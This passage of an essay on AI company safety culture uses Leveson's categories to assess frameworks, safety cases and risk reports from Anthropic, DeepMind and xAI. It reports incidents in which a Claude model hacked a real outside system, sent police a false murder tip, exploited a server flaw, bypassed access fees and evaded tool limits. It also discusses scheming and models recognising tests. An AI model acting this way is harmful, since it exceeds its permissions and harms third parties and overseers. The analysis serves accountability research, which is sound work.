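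Greenblatt also expects safety cases with a less conservative threshold to have relatively small effects on AI companies, especially less responsible ones. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him on this.

### Ritual and bad news

Kroll and colleagues say the most about culture. One of their "unlearned lessons" is "no bad news", where staff hide problems that might affect output or that nobody knows how to solve. This is very close to Leveson's culture of denial. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The bank responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after selling bonds at a loss. Their example among technology companies is Meta, whose chief operating officer named a personal conference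 room "Only Good News". Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified that the company had ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

They list three signs of the same problems in AI: companies sideline research on harms, route findings through lawyers and publicists, and give safety reviewers no power to veto a release. These are reasonable things to look for. But the list names no AI company, and the Meta examples concern social media, so it is not evidence that AI companies have such a culture.

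Their account of documents is closer to Leveson's paperwork culture. In what they call symbolic compliance, a firm adopts the outward signs of safety, such as a voluntary code, without changing its core practices. Documentation can become one of the "expensive but meaningless rituals", a phrase they take from a study of auditing. They think records do help when people use them to make design choices, decide on releases and investigate failures.

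This depends heavily on whether the people involved care about the result. If they don't, most safety measures turn into box-ticking, and even a compulsory test may not help, as car companies showed when they cheated on emissions tests. Concern may also be harder to sustain at an AI company than on a submarine, where the crew share the danger. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall mainly on other people. Routines such as checklists keep safety in people's minds elsewhere, but they suit familiar dangers better than ones nobody has faced before.

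Technology companies already use a practice that helps them resist commercial pressure, called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance how much disruption a service may suffer, and when disruption exceeds that limit, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but they face some consequences and a review afterwards. Kroll and colleagues think this works because leaders commit early to protecting the company's reputation for reliability. An outage costs the company money, however, while an unsafe release may mostly harm other people. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, Kroll and colleagues expect the company to keep such a commitment only under outside pressure, such as regulation.

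## Do AI companies show the signs Leveson describes?

Leveson's types describe what people in an organisation do with warnings, rules and documents. Outsiders see only part of this at AI companies, through what the companies publish, the incidents they disclose and a few outside reviews. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The fullest recent evidence is about Anthropic, largely because it has published a lot about its own failures and let METR examine internal data. A company that disclosed less could look better without being safer.

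### Paperwork

A safety framework is paperwork, in Leveson's sense, if nobody changes a model, a safeguard or a release date because of it. Outsiders rarely see those decisions, but they can check whether a framework contains commitments specific enough to affect such decisions.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the frameworks of 12 companies. They drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave equal weight to four areas. A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed the scores.

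| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The standard is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues say that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the companies could do much better by adopting one another's provisions. A company that matched the best of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

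The wording of the frameworks is more direct evidence for the paperwork charge than the total scores are. Most companies say they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, or use similar phrases, and it is unclear who makes the final decision. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Such a document would be little help to an engineer who wanted to delay a release.

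The grading is seriously limited because it covers documents and cannot show how companies behave. A company that ignored a detailed framework would still score well, and a company with a thin framework would score badly even if its staff were careful. The graders also checked only whether a commitment was present, not whether it was any good. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Other graders, who consider more than frameworks, rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

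Some of this conduct is visible at xAI. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, although its framework committed it to sharing those results. Grok 4 also exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and the final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out. xAI may have removed them for reasons other than Grok 4's results, but they did not constrain Grok 4.

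Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming is a harder example. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims the developer did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both top human-level stealth and awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers describe spending about four person-months on the published argument. They read it independently, modelled the system, and worked out ways the system could cause severe harm. Then they searched each step of the argument for defeaters and built counter-arguments. Google DeepMind played a small part in the review, clarifying the main claim beforehand and having a chance to comment on a draft.

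Several of the gaps they found concern what the safety case covers. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said whether the "model" included its tools and memory. It also had not said whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Dobbe's complaint about judging a model without its setting applies here.

The argument itself also has gaps. Google DeepMind claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found neither in the paper. They offered counterexamples that did not require stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight's loss is below the reviewers'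 own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the damage from the CrowdStrike outage is well above it, which is enough to put the claim in doubt.

The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on Gemini's deployment or it was only a research exercise. If it was research, Google DeepMind never meant it to control a release, so the criticism that it was mere paperwork does not apply. The reviewers also praised the safety case as unusually explicit about its argument and what could undermine it, and they could examine it only because the company had published it.

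Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026, it reported a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too poorly framed to show much about the overall risk, and had counted one missing answer as a no. This is worrying even though the conclusion was probably right, because the same method could just as easily have produced a wrong one. On the other hand, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, which suggests that the report is used, since people seldom revise documents that nobody uses.

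Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, builds its case about misalignment from eight claims and lists ways the case could be wrong, which work much like defeaters. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points and leaves its conclusions unchanged. If he is right, listing these doubts did little to test the argument.

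### Denial

Signs of denial would include managers who dismiss credible warnings, and risk estimates lower than the company's own evidence supports. The best-documented test of the second sign is how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before it has safeguards ready.

Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause is plausibly AI doing the research. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

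In the August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*). METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it called a speed-up of more than two times "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

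METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, all provided by Anthropic between August and October. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Alongside the assessment, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed with Anthropic that the July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

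Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the framework's wording that the company had already crossed it.

In the private report, Anthropic took the possibility seriously, so people inside the company seem to have had a fairly realistic view while the public got a more reassuring one. This is not quite denial as Leveson describes it. But regulators and legislators are also part of the safety control structure, and they had only the public version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty, which is a good reason not to tell readers which side of the threshold the company was on. However, Anthropic also gave an outside evaluator the data to challenge its report, which managers who want only good news don't usually do.

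Anthropic has also been slow to notice several problems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three other incidents of this kind. It found the January one only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. So preparing for an outside review improved Anthropic's knowledge of its own models even before METR saw the transcripts.

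*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that report, highlights another problem discovered late, an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter) related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic disclosed the gap and raised its ratings for two of the four risks it assessed, though neither rating went above "low".

On 18 July, Claude submitted a false murder tip to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to find out. The company told the police on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). If these dates are right, Anthropic told the police within about three weeks of finding out, so most of the delay was in detection.

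Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee required to access data, and used link shorteners to evade a tool's limits. Some cases involved government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency. It also changed its operations, not just a document, by suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations.

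All these delays look more like broken feedback than denial, because Anthropic searched for bad news and published it. But a company that takes months to learn what its models did has an out-of-date picture of its risks, even if its managers want to know about problems.

The evidence on other companies is much thinner. METR has investigated the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and has tested how well OpenAI and Anthropic monitor their own agents. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 12% and 15% on governance, so they have written down little about who can challenge a decision, but their staff may still be able to do so. None of this evidence comes from a confidential survey like the one that exposed the false entries on the Deepwater Horizon.

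### Compliance

A company can mistake compliance for safety only if it has rules to comply with, and until recently AI companies had few. Around the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues count 12 that published one and six, including Mistral, that did not.

EU and California laws now refer to these frameworks. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework can be liable under SB 53 for up to $1 million per violation, though what counts as a violation remains unclear.

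If a company can be fined for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less, or to make vague commitments that are hard to violate, such as to "consider" a pause. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its more ambitious promises from becoming legally enforceable. Or it may think that the legal minimum is not enough, which would be evidence that it does not have a compliance culture.

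The Code of Practice goes beyond documents by asking signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. One sign it suggests is that anonymous surveys find staff comfortable raising concerns. This is close to what Leveson would look for. But a company can run a survey to satisfy a regulator, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey shows how much the results depend on who answers and how the questions are framed.

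Stelling and colleagues think that outside audits could hold companies to account even without firm public commitments, because auditors can verify what a company actually does. But auditors may check only process, as Britain's rail auditors did before the Ladbroke Grove crash. They can confirm that a company ran its listed tests and filed its reports without asking whether the tests were any good. One proposal would have third parties review whether each company complies with its own framework. Such a review would have caught xAI's missing model card. It would also let a company with good practices prove that it follows them, which it cannot do if only its documents are graded. But if a framework lets the company "consider" a pause, the reviewer can confirm only that the company did so. SUBSAFE's auditors avoid this problem because the program's requirements are specific.

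In its reviews, METR went beyond compliance and questioned the evidence and conclusions. A reviewer who checked only that Anthropic had published its risk reports on time would have passed both. Reviews like METR's need much more access, which the company controls. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

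In the November assessment, METR saw far more and had the right to disclose whether redactions affected its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the company for allowing the investigation but thinks Congress should want to see the full report. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".
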